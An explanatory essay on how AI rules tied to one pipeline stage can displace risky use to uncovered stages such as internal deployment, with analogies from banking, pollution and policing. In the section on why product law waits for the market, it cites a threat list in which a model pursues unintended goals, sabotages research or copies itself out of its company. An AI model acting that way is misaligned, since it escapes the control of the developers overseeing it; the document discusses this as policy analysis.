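# Displacement of risky AI use to unregulated stages of a pipeline

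## What is a stage of an AI pipeline, and how does a rule attach to one?

Displacement occurs when a rule causes an activity to move from somewhere the rule applies to somewhere it does not. The idea comes up most often in the study of crime. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police in the United States, defines crime displacement as the relocation of crime to another place, time, target, offence or tactic as a result of an effort to prevent it. Risky AI use could similarly move between stages of a process. Companies build AI systems in stages, and organisations use those systems to make decisions in stages, but many AI rules apply at only one stage, such as the public release of a model, a very large training run, or the final decision about a person. If a rule makes one stage more burdensome, a company might do the risky thing at an earlier or later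 stage instead.

A stage is one step in making or using an AI system. This section describes two pipelines because displacement affects the rules on building models differently from the rules on judging people.

### From data to a released model

Developers first collect and clean the text, images and computer code used to train a large model. In pretraining, a long and costly computation, the model learns to predict that data and picks up most of its general knowledge. (Some laws add duties when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations.) In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This turns the model into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers usually also train it to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

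The developer's own staff then start using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the period of internal use for OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly six months. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters in the customer versions.

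The next stage, which is optional, is limited release. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan at the time for a general commercial release, citing the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual, gated and hosted release among the options. A gradual release widens over time, a gated release admits only approved users, and a hosted release lets users send requests to a server without getting a copy of the model. Public release makes the model available to anyone, through a hosted service or as a download of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

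Other companies then adapt the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes these downstream developers as firms that fine-tune, modify or scaffold a model. Scaffolding means wrapping the model in software that gives it tools and a task. If the weights are downloadable, these firms can do all this on their own machines, where the original developer can't see it.

### From a score to a decision

The other pipeline begins with a finished system and ends with a decision about whether someone gets a job, a loan or a hospital bed. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. Software scores each applicant, perhaps by estimating how well they would do the work, then ranks them and passes on the top 50. A recruiter reads those 50 files, possibly with the scores in view, and a manager hires three people.

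The ranking stage consists of the software's scoring, sorting and filtering. Human review and the final decision come after it. Most people would call only the manager's choice a decision, but the software filtered out 950 applicants before anyone read about them.

The pipelines can overlap. If the employer's supplier built the screening tool by fine-tuning a general model, the tool belongs to the adaptation stage of one pipeline and the ranking stage of the other, and different laws may apply to it at each stage.

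### Trigger, definition and exemption

A legal duty attaches to a stage through its trigger, the event or fact that makes the duty apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares American and European rules as of January 2026 and gives examples of such triggers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, requires a developer to produce a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, so the trigger is deployment.

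The definition of a stage determines which activities trigger a rule. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a model used only inside the company that developed it would not count as deployed, even if ten thousand employees used it every day.

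An exemption removes cases that the rule's trigger and definitions would otherwise cover. For example, the EU's AI Act exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

A gap in each of these needs a different fix. Lawmakers can add a new triggering event, reword a definition or narrow an exemption, but each change fixes only its own kind of gap. A single law can also attach different duties to different stages, so it is usually more useful to ask which stage a particular duty covers. The Senate bill would require every covered developer to hand over code and model weights on request, whether or not the system is deployed, while its ban on non-compliant systems would apply only at deployment.

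Rules on decisions have the same parts. For example, a law might give people a right to an explanation of any automated decision. Whether the 950 rejected applicants could use that right would depend on whether the law counts falling below a cut-off as a decision or only as a place in a list.

### Why product law waits for the market

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) traces "placing on the market", "putting into service" and most of the AI Act's other working terms to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product-safety law, and in particular to a 2008 decision. The European Commission's *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?* explains "placing on the market" as it applies to energy-using goods. A manufacturer or importer places a product on the market by making it available in the Union for the first time, for payment or free, and can do so only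 once for each individual item. The term generally excludes goods that a firm makes for its own use. Some product laws cover those goods anyway, often through the term "putting into service", which means supply for first use and can include use by the supplier itself.

This is a sensible trigger for rules on products such as toys and toasters. By then the design is settled, one identifiable company is responsible for it, and an inspector can buy a sample and test it without entering the factory. No customer has the product yet, so nobody has been harmed. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, accepts that crash tests, choking tests and clinical trials suit products whose main risk is to the consumer. It adds that testing before release would also suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or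 mass adoption.

Kwon and Casper identify two assumptions that come with the trigger. One is that development ends before use begins, but a model in internal use may still be developed every day. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do things that nobody assessed, even though nothing resembling a launch has happened. The model may also be helping to build its successor, which makes it both a working tool and a piece of research.

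The other assumption is that harm comes from outside users. METR lists harms that need no customer: thieves steal the weights, employees misuse the model, or the model pursues goals that nobody intended and sabotages research or copies itself out of the company. Theft is hard for any rule about use to address. A company can end the risk from a particular use by withdrawing a public service or telling its staff to stop, but a trained model can be stolen whether or not anyone uses it. METR bases this list on reasoning about what could go wrong rather than on recorded incidents, and it still considers testing before release probably necessary.

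Some safety laws apply before a product reaches the market. Stix and colleagues point to biological agents, new chemical substances and pesticides as fields to study for safeguards at earlier stages. Kwon and Casper add that American drug companies submit trial protocols before they test on people, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. Market entry is one possible trigger for a rule, and it works best for goods that are harmless before they are sold.

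### Four things that are easy to confuse

Tolmer, an invented company, makes models that are good at finding security flaws. Its country passes a rule requiring developers to test how much such a model would help an attacker, and to file the results with a regulator, before releasing it to the public. The rule does not apply to internal use.

Tolmer's engineers have always worked with each new model for four months before customers get it, and they still do under the rule. An engineer could use the model to attack a bank during those months, and no duty applies. This is a coverage gap because Tolmer has not moved any of its AI use to another stage, and the gap would exist even if the company had never heard of the rule. Anyone can find such a gap by reading the statute closely, which is essentially what Kwon and Casper do. They also warn that the most capable systems may stay inside companies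 as a result, but that is a prediction about company behavior and cannot be confirmed by reading legal texts.

Now suppose Tolmer had planned to sell a model called Heron in March but cancels the sale after reading the rule. Instead, its own staff run Heron on clients' networks, and the clients buy a report. A powerful model is still probing networks. In response to the rule, Tolmer has legally moved this use to a stage with no duties, which is an example of displacement.

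If Tolmer instead gave 200 paying customers a login and listed them in its records as employees, it would have released the model and broken the rule, which is unlawful evasion. The rule already covers that conduct, so the remedy is enforcement. When a rule's terms are vague, a company may not know whether a given arrangement is lawful until a court decides. For example, it may be unclear whether a contractor who works mostly for a client counts as an insider.

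Tolmer also keeps a model called Plover in-house. The board decided this the previous autumn, before anyone had drafted the rule, because rivals kept training cheap imitations on the outputs of its released models. Plover would therefore have stayed in-house even without the rule. Heron and Plover look the same to outsiders, since both are capable models that Tolmer hasn't released, but they differ in what would have happened without the rule. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public policy, calls what would happen without a proposal "business as usual" and uses it as the benchmark for every proposal.

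Plover is a plausible case. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because of the danger of misuse. A developer could hold back a model for either reason even in a country with no AI law.

Displacement does not always leave the public worse off. Guerette calls it benign when the relocated activity does less harm than the original and malign when it does more. Thirty trained employees running Heron may be safer than ten thousand strangers running it, but they could be less safe if their version has had its refusals removed.

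### What would show that displacement had happened

Guerette warns that most claims of displacement are based on supposition. To support such a claim, an investigator has to show that the activity fell at the covered stage, that it rose at an uncovered stage, and that the rule caused both changes.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* explains how to measure displacement of crime. Investigators measure the problem before and after the intervention in at least three areas: the area police targeted, an area where offenders might plausibly have gone, and a similar control area that the intervention could not have affected. In its worked example, crimes fall from 200 to 100 in the targeted area but rise from 100 to 150 in a nearby area, which cancels half of the gain. In a second nearby area, crimes fall from 75 to 50, which the guide counts as diffusion, a benefit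 that spreads beyond the target. The net reduction is 75 crimes. Diffusion could also occur with AI if Tolmer began to test its models before internal use because it would need the results later anyway.

Carried over to AI, the areas become stages, and the control might be a country without the rule. The figures here are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released, country with the rule | 40 | 25 | −15 |
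| Models kept inside, country with the rule | 10 | 19 | +9 |
| Models released, country without it | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Models kept inside, country without it | 10 | 14 | +4 |

A quick look at the top two rows suggests that 9 of the 15 lost releases, or 60%, turned up again as internal models. But releases were falling and internal models multiplying in the other country too. Subtracting those background changes leaves 10 releases that the rule suppressed and 5 extra models inside:

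displacement rate = (9 − 4) / (15 − 5) = 50%

The displacement rate is the share of the activity suppressed at the covered stage that reappears at another stage. A rate of zero would mean the rule simply stopped the activity, and a rate above 100% would mean there was more of it than before. Counting models is a crude measure because one model may do a thousand times the work of another. The Center advises using several measures at once for much the same reason.

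Real data on AI would be much harder to interpret than that table. A control must be unaffected by the rule, but a developer that sells one model worldwide may change its plans everywhere when one large market changes its law. Companies also anticipate rules, so the "before" figure has to predate the announcement. And because there are only a handful of developers at the frontier, one firm's change of strategy can shift the totals substantially.

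The worst difficulty is that internal use is harder to observe than public releases, which anyone can count. Internal use, as Kwon and Casper stress, produces none of the user reports, press coverage or outside research that a product on sale attracts, and regulators learn mainly what companies choose or are obliged to disclose. An observer may therefore see the fall at the covered stage but have no figures for the uncovered one, and so be unable to tell whether a rule stopped every risky model or displaced them all. Dated internal plans could help to distinguish the two cases. A board paper that cancels Heron's launch and gives the new rule as the reason would be better evidence about Tolmer than any count of releases.

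## Why would a rule on one stage move activity to another?

A rule that burdens an activity at one stage makes the other stages relatively more attractive places to do it. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, described this effect in banking. Effective regulation puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to firms just outside its boundary, so business moves to the firms outside. An AI developer often works on both sides of the boundary, so it can move an activity without losing it to a rival.

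### Four moves

Tolmer, the invented company from the previous section, has to test its models before releasing them to the public. It could comply, drop the product, or obey the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) call this third option "avoision", meaning conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They searched the EU's AI Act for loopholes much as a security tester searches software for vulnerabilities. Their examples and Tolmer's fall into four types of move.

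Tolmer can hold the activity back at an earlier stage, as it did when its own staff ran Heron and clients received only a report. Yew and colleagues describe a similar arrangement across a border. A company runs its model outside the EU and shows the outputs to staff there, who then make decisions about people inside the EU. The Act applies where a system's output is used in the Union, but the company could argue that only a human decision crossed the border. (The drafters anticipated something like this. An explanatory recital extends the Act to output that a company intends for use in the Union.)

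A company can avoid a rule on one stage by relabelling its activity as another. The AI Act's exemption for scientific research does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could describe product work as research. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules, under which it killed about 330 whales a year. A company might also make a small design change to support the new label, such as putting a person between the software and the outcome, then argue that the software only gives advice. People tend to over-rely on such advice, so the risk may hardly change.

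A developer can split an activity into parts that each fall below a rule's threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Tolmer could train two specialised models with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each and send every request to whichever suited it better. Training both would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither model would exceed the threshold.

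A developer can also hand the activity to someone else. The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it. A customer that changes the system's intended purpose can become the provider. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the intended purpose narrowly, so that more of their customers take over the provider's duties. Yew and colleagues cite a precedent in EU data protection law, where Microsoft argued that a school, not Microsoft, had to tell students what happened to their data.

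*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists similar responses, including passing risk to downstream users and switching to less visible practices, and argues from incentives that they are normal behavior for competing firms. When Yew and colleagues wrote, there was little evidence of companies doing these things under the AI Act, which they attributed to the law being so new. Most of their support comes from other fields.

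### When moving pays

Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, quotes a simple test from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer: planning around a rule is rational as long as the regulatory savings outweigh the added transaction costs. For a company choosing between stages, the condition is:

compliance cost saved > cost of switching

The cost of switching includes any income the company gives up. Suppose Tolmer would earn $10 million by selling Heron to the public and spend $3 million complying with the rule, which leaves $7 million. If Tolmer keeps Heron inside and sells reports, it earns $8 million and spends $0.5 million setting up the service, which leaves $7.5 million. Moving saves $3 million in compliance and costs $2.5 million in lost income and setup, so Tolmer moves. If compliance cost $2 million, Tolmer would comply.

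The second condition is that the activity must still be worth doing after the move. If clients would pay only $0.3 million for the reports, the service would lose money, and a rule expensive enough to make public sale unprofitable would end the Heron project. Harm at the covered stage would fall without reappearing at another stage.

Companies face different costs, so a rule will usually displace some of them and not others. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. €400,000 is 20% of the budget of a €2 million project but 0.4% of the budget of a €100 million one. Neither company would spend €1 million on a reorganisation to avoid that bill, but both might avoid it by relabelling if that took a lawyer two weeks.

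Switching can take little effort when it only requires changing documents. Before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, became responsible for the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman gives this as an example of a company reducing its exposure to a strict law.

Heavier fines do not necessarily discourage lawful moves. The AI Act's largest penalties, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, make breaking the rule very expensive, but a company that has lawfully left the rule's scope pays no penalty. If the rule's definition is loose, a high fine may therefore lead companies to move the activity to an unregulated stage instead of evading the rule.

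### What displacement does to total harm

A company's move shows that a rule has leaked, but the rule may still have reduced harm. Suppose it suppresses A units of activity at the covered stage and each unit did an amount of harm h. That removes Ah of harm. A share d of the activity, the displacement rate, reappears at another stage where each unit does k times as much harm, which adds dkAh. The net reduction is:

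Ah − dkAh = Ah(1 − dk)

In an example with invented figures, a rule suppresses 100 risky uses that each did one unit of harm. If 40% of them reappear at an uncovered stage (d = 0.4) and each then does 1.5 units of harm (k = 1.5), 60 units come back and total harm falls by 40. If 80 uses reappeared instead, they would do 120 units of harm, and the public would be worse off than without the rule. In general, the rule increases total harm when dk exceeds 1. At a displacement rate of 40%, each displaced use would have to do more than 2.5 times as much harm as it did at the covered stage.

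The 40% is a share of the suppressed harm, which may be a small part of the total. If there were 500 uses before the rule, total harm falls from 500 units to 460, or by 8%.

Climate economists use almost the same calculation. Ritz (2009), in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*, defines leakage as the share of the emissions cut by regulated firms that reappears as extra emissions from unregulated ones. If the regulated firms don't change how cleanly they produce, leakage equals the relative dirtiness of the unregulated firms multiplied by the share of output that moves to them, or k times d.

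Ritz's full formula also counts what happens to firms that stay under the rule, since a carbon price gives them a reason to produce more cleanly. The same effect matters for AI. In the example, 400 uses remain at the covered stage, and if testing makes each of them 10% less harmful, harm falls by another 40 units. In the bad case, where 80 uses move and do 120 units of harm, the total would be 480, which is below the original 500. So dk > 1 implies net damage only if the rule does little to reduce the harm from uses that remain at the covered stage.

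Research on banking shows why k deserves as much attention as d. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022) describes one calibrated model in which tighter capital rules enlarge the lightly regulated "shadow" banking sector but still make the financial system safer. *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments* (Dávila and Walther, 2024) similarly concludes that somewhat stricter bank rules are worthwhile in American mortgage lending, even though some activity moves to shadow banks, unless banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks do substantially more harm.

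For AI, nobody has a good estimate of k. It could be below 1 for Heron's few trained users, or above 1 if their version of the model doesn't refuse requests. An average could also mislead if most of the expected harm comes from one rare event, such as the theft of a model's weights.

### A rule that moves the safety work

As well as moving risky activity, a rule can change who does the work of making a product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* as a game between a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening.

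The game runs in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level x, at a cost of x² (times a cost parameter).
4. The specialist adds a further amount y, at a cost of y² (times its own cost parameter).
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, x + y, and the two companies share it.

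Either company can walk away, leaving both with nothing. Cost rises with the square of the safety level, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last, and two companies that each do half the work spend less in total than one company doing it all.

Suppose every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, the specialist chooses y to maximise ½(x + y) − y². Extra safety earns it ½ per unit at a marginal cost of 2y, so it adds y = 0.25 whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same trade-off and contributes x = 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

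Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, just below the product's current safety of 0.5. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever the developer contributes. If the developer contributes nothing, it collects half of 0.49, or 0.245, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The specialist then has to supply all 0.49 itself, at a cost of 0.2401. That leaves it a profit of 0.0049, which is slightly better than walking away. The floor has reduced final safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

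If the regulator instead sets safety floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, each company adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives half of a revenue of 1. Both earn 0.25, more than without any rule, and the product is twice as safe.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
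| Floor of 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.5 on developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The row for the developer alone shows why the companies don't reach the better outcome by themselves. Suppose they agreed to contribute 0.5 each. Once the developer had contributed, the specialist would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the agreed 0.5. The smaller contribution would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device here because it enforces a promise that the two companies could not otherwise trust.

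These calculations agree with the paper's general propositions. With an equal split, the specialist takes part under a floor θ only if the developer contributes at least θ − √(θ/2). At θ = 0.49 this minimum is slightly below zero, so the specialist takes part even if the developer contributes nothing. At θ = 1 the minimum is about 0.29, which is less than the 0.5 that the developer's own floor already requires.

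By the same reasoning, a floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. The developer gains by contributing nothing once half the floor is worth more than 0.1875, which happens when the floor is above 0.375. The lowest floors in this range do the most damage, cutting safety by almost a quarter. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such range exists for every fixed split in which both companies get a share. The range is wider when the developer's share is larger.

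The equal split is a simplification. In the paper's worked proof, the companies bargain again once they know about the 0.49 floor, and they choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer's share rises to 351/400, or about 88%, and the specialist makes no profit. The developer now contributes 0.245 to safety instead of nothing, but final safety still falls to 0.49.

### How much depends on the assumptions

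In the model, safety is one number, so a unit from the specialist perfectly replaces a unit from the developer. Real safety work is less interchangeable, since a hospital supplier can check a chatbot's medical advice but can't secure the developer's copy of the weights or remove dangerous material from the pretraining data. If a regulator tested only the finished product, a developer might cut exactly the work that the test didn't detect, and the real loss would be larger than 0.01. If customers noticed that the specialist couldn't make up for the missing work, revenue would fall and the developer would have less reason to cut it. Laufer and colleagues extend the game to two attributes, safety and performance, and again find that floors just under the unregulated safety level backfire, but safety is still a single number in that version.

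The model also assumes that nobody breaks the rule. The developer cuts back only because it trusts the regulator to make the specialist do the work. If the developer contributes nothing and the specialist ignores the floor, the specialist adds its usual 0.25. Final safety is then 0.25, and the developer earns 0.125, less than if it had contributed. With these numbers, the developer gains from cutting back only if it thinks the specialist is more than about 52% likely to comply. Poor enforcement therefore makes the developer less likely to withdraw, but if it withdraws and the specialist cheats, safety falls by half.

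Each company also knows the other's costs exactly. If the specialist's costs were instead just over 2% higher than the developer believed, the specialist's profit of 0.0049 would disappear, it would walk away, and both would get nothing. A careful developer would leave some margin, for example by contributing 0.05. This would cost the developer only 0.0025 and keep the specialist from walking away even if the specialist's costs were 25% higher than expected. Final safety would still be 0.49. Uncertainty about costs probably makes the developer's withdrawal less extreme without preventing the backfire.

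The timing of the bargain may matter more than any of this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms, and finds that a stricter safety floor on those firms never reduces the developer's investment in safety. A floor below the level the firms would choose anyway has no effect. In this setup, the firms negotiate their fees after the developer has done its safety work. A firm that must meet a floor saves money if the AI model it receives is already safer, so it will pay more for access, and the developer gets some return on its effort. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on the split beforehand, so the developer can't charge extra for reducing the specialist's work.

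A developer that sells access to a finished model at a negotiated price is more like the one in Tsoy's paper, while a developer that signs a revenue-sharing deal before training is more like the one in the backfiring game. Both papers are theoretical, and Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Together they give reason to check whether a rule on specialists would backfire in a particular market, but they don't justify a general presumption against such rules. However, Tsoy finds that strict floors can cut profits so far that firms stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

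### When to expect no displacement

A rule on one stage moves activity to another when the second stage can substitute for the first. When the stages are complements, meaning that each depends on the other, a rule on one tends to reduce activity at both. Dávila and Walther work out what this means for a regulator who can't regulate every decision. If the unregulated activity is harmful and substitutes for the regulated one, the best rule is less strict than the direct harm alone would justify, because part of the activity will move to the unregulated stage. If the activities are complements, the best rule is stricter, because it also reduces harm from the unregulated activity.

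Internal use of a model can substitute for its release or depend on it. If Tolmer sells reports instead of access to Heron, internal use substitutes for release. But if Tolmer could afford to train Heron only by selling it to the public, a rule that stopped the sale would also leave the staff without Heron to use. Likewise, a company that pretrains fewer models has fewer to fine-tune, unless it can get the same capability by training an older one further.

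Switching may also be too difficult or expensive. Pollman reviews Fleischer's explanations for why companies don't exploit the many differences between laws more often. Some laws contain anti-avoidance clauses that apply to a transaction's substance, whatever its form. Restructuring takes time and money, and a company may need the goodwill of officials later. Fleischer also lists lawyers' ethics and professional reputation, but regards these as almost trivial in practice. Pollman adds that laws come in bundles. A company that moves to a country for its AI rules might also have to accept its courts, taxes and labour market. This discourages moves abroad much more than moves between stages in the same building.

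Public anger can also make avoiding a rule less attractive. Uber had built software called Greyball, which showed some officials a fake version of its app so they could not catch the company operating illegally. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, citing Greyball and failures such as its handling of crime reports. Uber got a shorter licence in 2018, after agreeing to new local management and an independent board to oversee its British operations. Pollman notes that this kind of pressure works only when the public can see what a company is doing. People could see Uber's cars on the street, but few outsiders would notice if an AI developer kept a model for its own staff.

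## How much activity has moved when rules covered only one stage?

The best measurements of displacement come from banking, pollution and crime, where governments collect figures on both the activity a rule covers and the activity it doesn't. Police use of face recognition is a closer parallel to risky AI use, but few police forces keep good records of it.

### Bank lending

A capital requirement is the minimum share of its lending that a bank must fund with its owners' money instead of borrowed money. British regulators used to set a separate requirement for each bank and change it over time. These requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not the British branches of foreign banks, which are legally part of the parent company and answer to its home regulator. A branch and a subsidiary could therefore compete for the same borrower under different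 rules.

*Does Macro-Pru Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2012) used this difference to measure how much lending moved. Regulated banks lent less when their requirements rose, and foreign branches lent more when requirements rose for a comparable group of regulated banks. The branches' extra lending replaced about a third of the reduction.

A recession that hit every lender at once would not easily explain this pattern, because requirements changed at different times for different banks. A more serious worry is that regulators may raise requirements for banks whose loans already look shaky. Those banks might have cut their lending anyway, and the branches would then have gained customers because their rivals were weak.

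In the American mortgage market, the shift was larger and slower. Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits and so escape most bank rules. Their share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks pulled back more where new regulation burdened them more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. The economists attributed about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology.

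That 60% is the share of the shadow banks' growth that regulation explains. It is not a displacement rate, which would be the share of the banks' lost lending that shadow banks replaced. Regulation could explain most of the growth of a small shadow banking sector that replaced little of the lending banks had cut.

A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues concludes that economists can't judge a bank rule without modelling how shadow banks respond to it. In its simulations, quantitative easing (large-scale bond purchases by a central bank) affected lending much more than changes in capital requirements did. A researcher who ignored these purchases could wrongly attribute their effects to the rules.

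### Air pollution

Under the US Clean Air Act, a county falls out of compliance if even one of its air monitors records too much of a pollutant. The state then has to reduce pollution there, partly by setting limits for individual factories. A company can respond by producing more at one of its plants in another county, or by putting its waste into water instead of air. One power plant installed scrubbers that sprayed its exhaust with water and chemicals, then dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

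Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, looked for both responses in the reports that large American plants file on their chemical releases. Air quality data showed that regulators concentrated on plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded a violation. Gibson therefore counted only those plants as regulated and compared changes in their emissions with changes at other plants. The regulated plants cut their particle emissions to air by 38% and increased their emissions to water by 105%.

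The second percentage is bigger mainly because it starts from a smaller base. Plants released about six times as much into the air as into water, on average. A plant that put 600 pounds into the air and 100 into water would, at these rates, remove 228 pounds from the air and add 105 to the water. By weight, a little under half of the improvement would have reappeared in the water. (This is only a rough guide, since the estimate covers plants that already discharged into water, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.)

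Gibson calculated a displacement rate only for pollution that moved between plants. The average regulated company had 1.4 regulated plants, which had each released 8,970 pounds of particles a year. It also had 21 unregulated plants in the same broad industry, which had each released 717 pounds. Emissions at these sister plants rose by 13% for every regulated plant in the company:

reduction at regulated plants = 1.4 × 8,970 × 0.38 ≈ 4,772 pounds

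increase at sister plants = 21 × 717 × 0.13 × 1.4 ≈ 2,740 pounds

displacement rate = 2,740 / 4,772 ≈ 57%

The published version, *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019), reports an 11% rise at sister plants. If the other figures stayed the same, the displacement rate would be about 49%.

Even so, the move between plants may have been benign. The sister plants were in counties with cleaner air and, on average, about a third as many people, so the same smoke probably harmed fewer of them. Gibson did not estimate the total effect on health, and the extra water pollution would reduce any benefit.

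The evidence that regulation caused these changes is fairly strong. Air emissions at the regulated plants were roughly flat in the years before regulation and fell afterwards. Plants that released nothing into the air, and so had nothing to move, showed no rise in water emissions. When a company's plant was in a non-compliant county but more than eight kilometres from the monitor that recorded the violation, its sister plants did not pollute more. However, the emissions figures are mostly companies' own engineering estimates, and the increase in water pollution was not statistically significant at some of the other distances Gibson tried.

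An earlier study, Greenstone's *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (2003), found no evidence that the Clean Air Act had moved the iron and steel industry's pollution between air, water and ground from 1987 to 1997. It treated every plant in a non-compliant county as regulated. When Gibson did the same, the estimated effects on water and land also fell to nearly zero, because regulators had left most of those plants alone. Averaging over all the plants in a county can hide a large response from the few that regulators targeted.

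This explains how both results could be right, but it doesn't show what happened in steel. In primary metals, the broader industry that includes steel, Gibson found that water emissions rose by 219% while air emissions fell by only 4%. That is an odd pattern if plants were replacing air emissions with water emissions. Few metal plants were close enough to a monitor to count as regulated, so the figures for this industry are much less reliable than the overall ones.

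### Crime

Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder to commit, for example through better locks or a redesigned tram stop. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects. Many evaluators looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covered 572 checks in all. Evaluators found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion, the spread of benefits beyond the target, in 27%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type.

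| Where crime could have moved | Checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearby places improved more often than they got worse, but in every other row displacement was more common than diffusion. Those other rows may be more relevant to AI, because a developer that keeps a model in-house and sells its output has changed its method or timing more than its location.

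The percentages measure how often evaluators saw any displacement, however small, rather than how much crime moved. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the two amounts, less crime moved to another place, on average, than the project prevented. The Center cautions that such reviews may miss some displacement, since offenders can move to areas with no data or to crimes that victims rarely report.

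A large experiment in Bogotá had a less encouraging result. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to receive eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services, both or neither. The estimates suggest that crime fell modestly on the treated streets but rose nearby, especially property crime, although the city had expected nearby streets to benefit too. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

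Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a before-and-after comparison, though it is one experiment in one city. The experiment also shows why a displacement rate can be hard to estimate even with good data. The fall in crime on the treated streets was too small to distinguish reliably from zero, so dividing the crime that moved by that fall would give an almost meaningless rate.

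### Face recognition after city bans

Face recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns possible matches. By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to ban police from using it, according to a trade group that MacMillan (2024) cites in the *Washington Post*. MacMillan found that officers in two large cities with bans had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

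In San Francisco, where the ban took effect in 2019, police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. In Austin, which passed its ban in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to the face recognition service Clearview AI. Austin officers had explicitly asked for at least six of these, and it wasn't clear whether anyone had asked for the other seven. Some of the Austin searches produced matches, and at least two of the men matched were awaiting trial when the article appeared.

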